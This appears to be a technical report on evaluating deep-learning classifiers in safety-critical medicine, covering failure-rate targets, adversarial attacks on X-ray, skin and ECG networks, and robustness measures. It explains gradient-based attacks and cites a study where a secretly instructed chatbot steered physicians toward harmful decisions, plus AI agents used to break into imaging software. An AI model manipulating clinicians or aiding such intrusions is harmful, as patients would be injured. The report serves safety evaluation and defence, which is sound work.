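# Deep learning in safety-critical use: adversarial failure and the limits of evaluation

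## What a safety-critical system has to show before it is used

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Older examples include aircraft controls, railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants, and over several decades engineers have agreed on rules for deciding when such a system is safe enough to put into service. Deep learning, the newer technique behind most modern image recognition, trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Some of these networks now read medical scans or drive cars, but they fit the older rules poorly. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to shortcomings in the networks, including poor performance on data unlike the training data and vulnerability to malicious inputs.

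Many of these networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as an X-ray image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". To train one, developers collect many images, have people label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down a rule for telling the classes apart. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that training yields correlations between pixels and labels, with no explicit reasoning that an engineer could review line by line.

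Developers test the finished network on labelled images that they held back from training. These images are the test set, and the share that the network gets right is its accuracy. Testers treat each label as the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, but people usually assign labels by hand, so a label may be wrong and make the score misleading. Willers and colleagues warn that the score also comes out too high if the test images closely resemble the training images or if developers keep tuning the network until it does well on one particular test set.

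### Accuracy and safety

This report uses one invented example throughout. A network reads 100,000 chest X-rays a year for collapsed lung, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung. It can kill quickly if untreated. One scan in a hundred, or 1,000 a year, shows the condition. There is no second reader, so if the network marks a scan as clear, nobody looks at it again.

If 1,000 of 100,000 scans show a collapsed lung, a program that marks every scan as clear would be 99% accurate but miss all 1,000 cases. A network that finds 950 of them and raises a false alarm on 3% of the healthy scans would miss only 50 patients, yet its accuracy would be lower, at 97%, because false alarms count as errors.

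Accuracy misleads here because it gives every error the same weight. Equal weighting can also make a network look less safe than it is, as in an example from Willers and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch. A car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly endangers nobody, but the usual metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the bumper.

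A safety-relevant failure is a wrong output that can lead to injury or death. In the X-ray example it is a missed collapsed lung. (A false alarm could also do harm if someone put a drain into a healthy chest, but a doctor would normally examine the patient first, and the example leaves that risk out.) The failure rate is the probability of a safety-relevant failure per use, where a use may be a scan, a mile or an hour. The network with 50 misses a year has a failure rate of 50 in 100,000, or 0.05% per scan. Among scans that show a collapsed lung, its failure rate is 5%, so it is easy to make the network look safer by quoting only the per-scan figure.

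A failure rate also depends on the system's inputs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in actual use. Here it includes how many scans are positive, how many come from elderly patients, and how many come from an old machine in the emergency room. Suppose testers build a test set in which half the scans are positive, a sensible choice if they want to observe many collapsed lungs. The same network would then miss 2.5% of all the scans in the set, fifty times its failure rate in the hospital, and the testers would have to reweight the result to estimate the hospital rate. Reweighting works when they know how the two populations differ. Standard machine-learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the test data and the data in use come from the same distribution, but Houben and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in practice.

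### What an error costs

The harm to expect from a system in a year is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure

Safety engineers have long used a shorter version. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines risk as frequency times consequence. Frequency here is the first two factors multiplied together.

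An app that tagged a billion holiday photographs a year and got one in twenty wrong would make 50 million errors. The total harm would still be small, because an error such as tagging a dog as a sheep does almost no harm and the owner can correct it. The X-ray network makes only 50 safety-relevant errors a year, but if one missed patient in ten died (a figure chosen only for illustration), the expected harm would be five deaths a year.

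The more harm a failure can do, therefore, the lower the failure rate must be and the more accurately it must be known. If the developers of the photo app have underestimated their error rate by a factor of five, some users will be annoyed and the developers will have a reason to fix the app. The same mistake about the X-ray network means that twenty-five people die where five deaths were expected. A rough estimate from a convenient test set is good enough for the photo app but not for the X-ray network.

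The errors also differ in how easily people notice them, which the formula does not capture. The dog's owner can see that the tag is wrong, but a missed collapsed lung looks exactly like a correct "clear" until the patient gets worse, and even then someone has to connect the two. Aviation engineers call such faults latent failures, meaning that nobody detects them and no warning signals them when they occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its requirements on latent failures in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, after accidents and incidents in which they had played a part.

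### The figures that aviation and industry ask for

The rule for large passenger aircraft sets limits on failures in words rather than numbers. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault, a hazardous failure must be "extremely remote", and a major one must be "remote". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's accompanying guidance, gives the numbers. A catastrophic failure, which normally means two or more deaths and the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. On that scale, a missed collapsed lung, which can kill one person, would be closest to "hazardous".

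These numbers go back to the Concorde programme. The FAA treats them as guidelines for judging risk and says they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A calculation that arrives at 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Outside aviation, the general reference is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen reproduces the limits from the current edition, published in 2010. The last column below converts the upper hourly limit into years of continuous operation.

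| Level | Probability of failure per demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use) | One failure at the upper hourly limit in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

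A "demand" is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The per-demand column is for equipment that has to act less than once a year, such as an emergency valve, so it can't be used to rate the X-ray network SIL 1, even though the network's 5% miss rate on positive scans falls between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Both columns allow about the same number of failures per year. At one demand a year, a 10% chance of failure means one failure in ten years, which is nearly the same as 10⁻⁵ per hour. The per-demand limits are higher because the equipment is used less often, which is consistent with the expected-harm formula.

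The X-ray network must detect 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, so the hourly column applies. Fifty misses a year is about 0.006 per hour, some 570 times the limit for SIL 1, the most lenient level. To get under that limit, the network could miss no more than one collapsed lung in about 11,400.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, made this comparison for image classifiers in general. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the usual benchmark, the best networks of 2020 had an accuracy somewhat under 90% for their first guess, and in the upper 90s if any of their first five guesses could count. Lohn put disease detection from medical images at a comparable level. These accuracies all mean more than one error per hundred uses. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even 10⁻³ failures per hour, the loosest level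 in aviation. The comparison is harsh, because it treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure and uses accuracies that are six years old. But even a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time would produce 36 wrong labels an hour at that speed, so a few more points of accuracy would not be enough.

Lohn concedes that one error in a million may be an unfair standard for image classification, since the networks already beat people on ImageNet. Critical systems have always relied on fallible people, and designers have had a century to build around human error. A radiologist would very probably fail SIL 1 too. It is also doubtful whether such numbers apply to software at all. Lohn quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C to the effect that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way they can for random hardware failures. Lundteigen similarly explains that a SIL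 sets both a numerical target and the rigour required in architecture, programming and procedure. The targets are best read as an indication of scale, but ordinary classifiers still fall short of them by several orders of magnitude.

But a component does not have to meet the target alone. Engineers can build a reliable system out of less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Suppose a radiologist checks every X-ray after the network and also misses one collapsed lung in twenty. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 2.5 patients a year instead of 50. That is still almost thirty times the SIL 1 limit, and independence is a generous assumption, because a faint collapse is hard for both of them to see. The invented hospital has no second reader so that the network has to meet the target alone.

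Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as ruling out neural networks in safety functions, because the standard asks for an explicit specification and for behaviour that people can understand and verify, whereas a network's specification is implicit in its training data. Voting on a new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, sorts AI software into three classes. It allows class I, allows class II if it meets the extra requirements of a separate specification, and for class III provides only that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The hospital X-ray software in the running example falls under medical-device law, so these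 standards are only a point of comparison for it.

### Two questions

A target is of little use unless someone can find out whether a system meets it. Posterior performance evaluation is the attempt to infer a finished network's failure rate from what people observe in testing and in use. It is "posterior" in the everyday sense because evaluators take the system as it stands and look at its record after the fact. It is also posterior in the Bayesian sense. Evaluators start with a prior, which is the set of probabilities they give to the possible failure rates before taking the observations into account. The posterior is the updated set of probabilities.

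Engineers also use "posterior probability" for the probability a classifier gives its own output, such as 98% for "no collapsed lung". That number applies to a single scan and is not a failure rate. Willers and colleagues report that networks tend to be overconfident, and that some common designs can give arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from anything in their training data. Evidence of the failure rate has to come from outside the network, and demonstrating the rates in the table above takes a great deal of testing.

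The second question is how an attacker affects that knowledge. Safety standards mostly leave attacks to separate security standards. IEC 61508 sets requirements for malicious acts only at the stage where engineers analyse hazards and risks, and the IEC refers readers to security standards. This separation is awkward for a neural network. Its failure rate is an average over an operational profile, the inputs it receives in normal use, such as scans of people who have fallen ill. Someone who deliberately alters a scan to make the network misread it, creating an adversarial example, chooses the input because the network fails on it. How often such inputs occur among ordinary patients therefore has no bearing on how often the attack succeeds.

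## Adversarial examples in medicine

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause an error, are older than deep learning. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) traces the first formal description to a 2004 study of spammers, who got advertisements past email filters with tricks such as adding innocent words. Adversarial images are stranger because they can look identical to the originals.

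How realistic an attack is depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, an attacker without this full knowledge often trains a similar network and alters an image to fool it, since the same image may also fool the target. This is called a transferred attack.

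A digital attack edits the image file after the scanner has produced it, while a physical attack changes something before the image is taken, for instance by fixing a patterned patch to the camera's lens. Some attackers would accept any wrong answer. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) call an attack directional when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "benign" for a malignant tumour. Someone who wanted to harm a patient would need the invented X-ray network to answer "clear" on a scan that shows a collapsed lung, while someone who wanted to bill for treatment would need it to report a collapsed lung on a clear scan.

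### How a small change reverses an output

Developers train a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the right answer. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if any one number in the calculation changed slightly. Developers use it to adjust the network's internal numbers so that the loss falls. An attacker applies the same method to the pixels of one image, adjusting them so that the loss rises while leaving the network unchanged.

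A very small classifier makes this easy to follow. Suppose an X-ray had only three pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier computed

score = 2a − 3b + c − 0.6

where a positive score means "collapsed lung". A scan of a collapsed lung has brightnesses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Its score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the classifier gets it right.

The gradient of this score is the list of weights: 2, −3 and 1. To lower the score, the attacker darkens a and c and brightens b. If each pixel can change by at most 0.05, the new brightnesses are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.45. These small changes all lower the score, which becomes 1.10 − 1.05 + 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the output flips to "clear".

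With more pixels, each change can be far smaller. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for these networks, has 50,176 pixels. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and the attacker moved every pixel by 0.001 in the harmful direction, the score would shift by about 0.5. If the pixels moved by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about 0.002, which is 224 times smaller.

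Real networks are not linear, but they contain many linear pieces. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the usual explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Because the gradient of a deep network changes as the image changes, a strong attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The standard method is projected gradient descent. In the notation of Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, slightly simplified, each step is

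x′ₜ = Clip{ x′ₜ₋₁ + α · sign( ∇ₓL( f(x′ₜ₋₁), y ) ) }

- x′ₜ is the image after t steps, and x′₀ is the original image, x.
- f is the network, so f(x′ₜ₋₁) is its output for the current image. y is the correct label, and L is the loss.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient for the pixels: how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.
- "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so that every pixel moves by the same amount.
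- α is the size of one step.
- Clip pulls back any pixel that has moved further than a fixed limit, ε, from its original value. This is the projection in the method's name, and ε is the attacker's budget.

The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. On the three-pixel scan, with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the score falls from 0.20 to 0.08 after the first step and to −0.04 after the second. A third step would move each pixel 0.06 from its starting value, so Clip limits the change to 0.05 and the score ends at −0.10.

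### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues ran this attack on medical images in 2018. They trained three networks on public collections to find different conditions: diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, melanoma in close-up photographs of moles, and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. All three networks used ResNet-50, an off-the-shelf design already trained on ImageNet photographs. The attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.02. The researchers judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

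The transferred attacks used images crafted on a separately trained network of the same design. The adversarial patch attacks used visible patterns that cover part of the image and work on any image. The table gives the share of test images that each network still got right.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Imperceptible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
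| Imperceptible change, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The networks were also more confident when they were wrong. The average probability they assigned to their own outputs was between 90% and 96% on unaltered images, and 100% under the white-box attack with imperceptible changes. A hospital that sent only low-confidence outputs to a doctor would therefore not have caught these errors.

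Finlayson and colleagues used the natural patch to rule out the possibility that any patch lowers accuracy by hiding part of the image. They took the real image that the network most confidently assigned to the wrong class, shrank it, rotated it and pasted it onto the images being classified. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, compared with near zero for adversarial patches.

The control is weaker than those accuracies suggest. The AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With natural patches, it fell from 0.94 to 0.54 for X-rays and from 0.86 to 0.48 for skin images. The X-ray network could barely tell the two groups apart, and it probably kept its 92.1% accuracy only because most of the test images were healthy. Covering part of the image therefore did harm,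 but occlusion alone would only reduce a network to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The adversarial patches brought the AUROC to between 0 and 0.004, which means that the networks ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

Suppose someone altered ten of the 1,000 scans in the invented hospital's year that show a collapsed lung. The network would normally have caught nine or ten of them, but now it misses all ten. The year's accuracy drops by about 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

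The transferred attacks had a large advantage because the attacker knew the target's exact design. Later results are more mixed. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tests a network that detects malaria parasites in blood-smear images and is compact enough for a phone. The network was right on 97.9% of ordinary images. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a multi-step white-box attack, but only to 81% when the attack was transferred from another network.

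In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report much more successful transfer, with average success rates between 53% and 100% across four collections of medical images. However, they never trained their seven networks on medical images, so their results are only weak evidence about diagnostic systems. A secret design probably protects some systems much more than others.

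### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and smartwatches now record simple ones. In a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network that classified ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The network had won a 2017 competition for this task and had an accuracy of 88%.

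The standard attack left the trace with small square steps that no heart produces, and two specialists who compared pairs of traces picked out the altered one 95% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore forced the changes to be smooth, after which the specialists picked correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the traces that the network had originally read correctly. To check that the altered traces still showed the same rhythm, the specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they gave both traces the same class in 246.5 of the pairs.

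*ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar attack. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original, although they noticed small disturbances, which they attributed to instrument noise. Their labels probably stayed the same because they judge rhythm by the distance between the peaks, and most of the changes fell in the valleys.

Han and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples are "not rare". They took one adversarial trace, added random noise to it a thousand times and smoothed the results, and the network misread all thousand. This is compatible with the 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues, which puts the chance of adversarial noise arising by accident near zero. Many traces close to an adversarial one also fool the network, but adding random noise to an ordinary trace hardly ever produces one.

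### Attacks since 2024

Critics of pixel-by-pixel attacks object that no scanner would produce such patterns. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, instead used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, steering the generator towards versions that a network would misread. In three networks that detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the attack lowered AUROCs from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. In networks that look for many diseases at once, it lowered them from around 0.8 to 0.44–0.49.

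A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. For the remaining quarter of images in the second test, the redrawing may have changed what the image shows, so a network that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. Pal and colleagues want several radiologists to repeat the assessment. Their networks were also mediocre to begin with. Their version of projected gradient descent barely affected two of the three atelectasis networks, which is surprising given the 0% reported in 2018, so the version they used may not have been strong.

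Newer medical systems often combine images with text, so an attacker might have to alter both. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) tested this with chest X-rays and their written reports. They measured each model's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. An attack on the images reduced an image-only model's score to 0. Of three models that also used the text, the best still scored 92, nearly as high as without an attack. Replacing words in the text as well reduced all three to between 0.7 and 31.

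This is weaker evidence for combining inputs than it appears. The text included the radiologist's findings and conclusion, so a model given the text could nearly do without the image. Replacing words alone lowered the combined models' scores to between 33 and 57, and the score of a clinical language model given only the text fell to 37. But the replacements were often absurd. One altered report contained the sentence "The lungs are authorize", an error any doctor would notice.

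Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) found in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that an attacker can get medical chatbots to give out falsehoods of the attacker's choosing.

### Is medicine especially exposed?

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 and 2019 that financial incentives make health care a likely place for adversarial examples to appear outside the laboratory. American doctors and hospitals are paid according to the diagnoses and procedures they report, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers already screen claims with machine learning. If they also required a network to confirm a diagnosis before paying, a dishonest doctor would have a reason to alter the image. As an example of such a doctor, Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years for performing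 more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A drug company could also alter the scans from a trial to make the results look better, and an insurer could hide mild eye disease in images to avoid paying for surgery.

Critics answered that a doctor who wants a positive result can commit fraud more simply, by sending in a photograph of someone else's melanoma. The reply is that medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check them against the patient's earlier ones. An adversarially altered image would pass that check because it would still match the patient.

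That is plausible, but it assumes that insurers use image networks to approve claims. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, could not find an insurer that did. Finlayson also expected that most doctors would be reluctant to send manipulated images and would prefer something deniable, such as rotating the photograph or choosing the most favourable of several.

Something like an adversarial attack already happens with billing codes. Insurers tend to reject claims that combine "metabolic syndrome" with obesity, so the Endocrine Society advised doctors to bill for the syndrome's component conditions instead. Finlayson and colleagues treat such practices as a forerunner of adversarial attacks. If these practices count, attacks on medical algorithms are common, but they are mostly disputes about payment. Attackers seeking money would also mainly want false positives,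 which can injure people through needless surgery. There is little money in hiding a real condition such as a collapsed lung. Finlayson thought attackers who simply want to hurt patients were unlikely, because people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem to have wanted to do it.

The next premise is that tampering is hard to detect in borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about whether a mole is cancerous or a scan abnormal. If an attacker alters only images that specialists could dispute, an expert who checks them later will find the network's answer defensible. This is a good reply to the objection that clinicians review the outputs, because a reviewer can only catch an answer that clearly contradicts the image.

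For clearer cases, review helps only if someone does it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-reading system that can diagnose without a clinician, and nobody could check every trace from millions of smartwatches. Reviewers can also be misled. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians decide on neurological intensive-care cases with help from a chatbot that was sometimes secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful choices. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% with those instructions, and only two physicians reported suspecting systematic manipulation. The 49% figure does not carry over to the X-ray network, which gives a one-word label and can't argue for it as a chatbot can, but it is a reason not to count on review as a complete safeguard.

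Medical images are also highly standardised. Chest X-rays are always taken in much the same position and at much the same exposure, so an attack on them has to work under less varied conditions than a sticker on a stop sign, which has to fool a car from most angles and in most weather. Many medical networks share a few public designs, which should make it easier for an attack developed on one network to work on another.

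All of these attacks require access to the image. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the ECG researchers themselves thought an attack on a real device would be difficult because it would require direct access. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders, though it may be shrinking, since Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattack. But an outsider who has broken in can also delete scans, swap them or hold them to ransom, all of which is easier than computing gradients. Access is much less of an obstacle for the people in the incentive argument, because the dermatologist takes the photograph and the drug company handles the trial's scans. The published abstract of the ECG study, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, advises particular care where someone has an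 incentive to cause a misclassification.

Last, hospital software changes slowly. Most American hospitals were still using a 1978 catalogue of disease codes in 2013, although its replacement had come out in 1990. A weakness in a deployed network could therefore persist for years. For now, though, the lack of any general fix is a bigger problem than slow updating. Detectors exist, but the one that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska built flagged an average of 3% of unaltered images while catching about 95% of altered ones. In the invented hospital, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms a year, and there might be no attacks to detect.

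Finlayson and colleagues suggested a safeguard that needs no change to the network. The scanner would store a short digital fingerprint of each image when it captures it, and a file edited later would no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal a patch on the lens, because the patch's pattern would already be in the image when the scanner took the fingerprint.

### Attacks on systems in use

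There appears to be no public record of anyone altering inputs to fool a clinical network in routine use. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that advanced attacks of this kind had "yet to be found in the health care context".

The nearest real case to an adversarial attack on medical AI is a break-in that used an ordinary software flaw, without any need to fool a network. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), hackers with suspected links to China used AI agents to attack a university server in September 2026. The server ran MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans and train networks on them. Within about 11 minutes, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in how the program stores uploads, which let them write files to the server. They took full control of it in a later session.

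The case is relevant to two of the objections above. The agents chose their own methods with little direction, so gaining access may be getting easier. The program's maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but a month later they had still not released a corrected version, and the latest release dated from 2024.

The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A successful attack would look to the hospital like any other missed diagnosis, and without a digital fingerprint of the original image, the hospital would have nothing to compare the altered one against. But the lack of recorded attacks also fits the critics' view that people who want to cheat or harm a hospital have easier ways to do it.

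Finlayson also put other problems ahead of adversarial attacks, such as patients who differ from those in the training data. Asked whether the attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" Finlayson studied them mainly because they help to measure how badly a network can do in the worst case, which matters in any safety-critical use, even if no one ever attacks the network.

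## Worst-case failure and probable failure

The attacks on the chest X-ray network measured its performance on the worst input an attacker can find. For a hospital without attackers, a more useful measure is how often the network fails on the scans the hospital receives. Researchers use "robustness" for both measures, and for a third that lies between them, so the same network can have a robustness of 0% under one definition and 97.6% under another.

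### Three quantities called robustness

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest allowed attack. For n test images,

adversarial accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where x′ᵢ is the i-th image after the attack, yᵢ is its correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words: attack every test image, count the ones that the network still gets right, and divide by the number of images. A single harmful change within the budget ε is enough to make an image count as a failure, and a million harmful changes make it no worse.

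The attack may also miss a harmful change. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that even a small greyscale image of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the budget, which is too many to check. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that are safe from every attack within that budget.

Probabilistic robustness replaces the attacker with chance. For one input x,

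PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is a random disturbance, often uniform noise within ε. In words: the probability that the network gives the correct answer when x is disturbed at random. Some papers ask only that the answer stay the same as before, but by that definition a program that marks every scan as clear would be perfectly robust. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, make the same point about a classifier that always answers "dogs", and they require the correct label.

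The failure rate covers everything the system meets in use. Zhao and colleagues write it as an integral over the operational profile, Op. Limited to safety-relevant failures, it is

p = ∫ 1[ x leads to a safety-relevant failure ] · Op(x) dx

The probability of a dangerous failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the network fails dangerously. An input that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, however badly the network handles it.

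### One bad disturbance in a million

Suppose any of a million equally likely disturbances can affect a scan of a collapsed lung, and exactly one makes the network classify the scan as "clear". An attacker who can find that one will succeed every time, so the worst-case robustness for this scan is zero. Its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%.

Both figures are correct. If all 1,000 of the invented hospital's collapsed-lung scans each year were like this one, chance disturbances would cause one miss in about a thousand years, while an attacker with access to the files could cause 1,000 misses in one year. A tester who tried 10,000 random disturbances on one scan would have a 99% chance of not finding the one that causes a miss.

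The three-pixel classifier from the previous section has the same gap. The attack changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05 and flipped the output. Random changes within the same limit flip the output one time in 36, so the probabilistic robustness is 97.2%. If the limit is lowered to 0.034, the attack still works, because it can lower the score by 0.204 and the score starts at 0.2, but random changes flip the output only about once in 177,000 tries.

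Real networks show it too. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. The table gives its results for three of those methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last two columns give the average probabilistic robustness when random noise can change each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.03 or 0.12.

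| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Robustness to noise of 0.03 | Robustness to noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 0.05% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.8% | 49.5% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Training on adversarial examples helped against both random noise and the attack, while training on random noise did almost nothing against the attack and helped only against random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

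That conclusion depends on averaging probabilistic robustness only over images that the network got right in the first place. If the other images count as failures, the standard network is right on about 92.6% of all images under the weaker noise, and the adversarially trained one on only 83.5%. Under the stronger noise, the adversarially trained network does better, at 79.5% against 44.6%. So which network would fail less often in use depends on how much noise it encounters.

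The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, compared seven training methods by the share of images for which fewer than one neighbour in 10,000 is harmful. The method that ranked first, with 90.6%, ranked last under attack, withstanding only 0.71% of attempts. The 90.6% does not give a failure rate, because it doesn't show how badly the network does around the remaining images. Mu and Lim (2025) criticise such thresholds because a tester can raise the score by tolerating more harmful neighbours. They prefer to measure the average probability that the network is right on a randomly chosen input after a random disturbance. If the inputs and disturbances are distributed as in actual use, this average is one minus the error rate in use.

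Adversarial examples are related to the errors that networks make under random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues for this link and reports that even networks trained on noise make many errors around most test images. A short calculation makes the link plausible. In a simple case, a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, and every pixel of a 224 by 224 image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary is about 2.3σ away from the image. The noise as a whole has a length of about 224σ, so a change aimed straight at the boundary needs only about a hundredth of that length to reach it.

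Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million would move the decision boundary from 2.3σ to 4.8σ away from the input. Random errors would become ten thousand times rarer, but an attacker would need a perturbation only about twice as large.

### When some inputs come from an attacker

Let p be the failure rate in ordinary use. Now suppose that an attacker alters a fraction a of the inputs and succeeds with probability s. The remaining inputs, a fraction 1 − a, still fail at the rate p, so

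overall failure rate = (1 − a)p + as

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) models the inputs a classifier receives in use as a mixture of manipulated and untouched ones, and the formula follows from this model.

A better X-ray network than the one described so far might have p = 0.0001, which means ten misses a year among 100,000 scans. If an attacker alters one scan in 10,000, or ten a year, and every attack succeeds (s = 1), the overall failure rate nearly doubles, to 0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 1, which is just under 0.0002.

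The next table gives the misses per year for three networks, again with s = 1. An attacker would choose scans that show a collapsed lung, and the network would have missed a few of those anyway, but the table does not include this small correction.

| Scans altered per year | Network with 50 ordinary misses | Network with 10 | Network with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 51 | 11 | 2 |
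| 10 | 60 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 | 150 | 110 | 101 |

The less often a network fails in ordinary use, the fewer attacks it takes to double its failure rate. If one network has a fiftieth as many misses as another without attacks, it has only a third fewer when attackers alter 100 scans a year.

Testers can estimate p from ordinary scans. They can estimate s by attacking the network themselves, at least for a given threat model. But they cannot estimate a from an ordinary test set, because a depends on who wants to alter scans, what they would gain and whether they can reach the files. Such a test set contains no attacks, or almost none, however large it is. The hospital's records are little better, since a successful attack looks like any other missed diagnosis.

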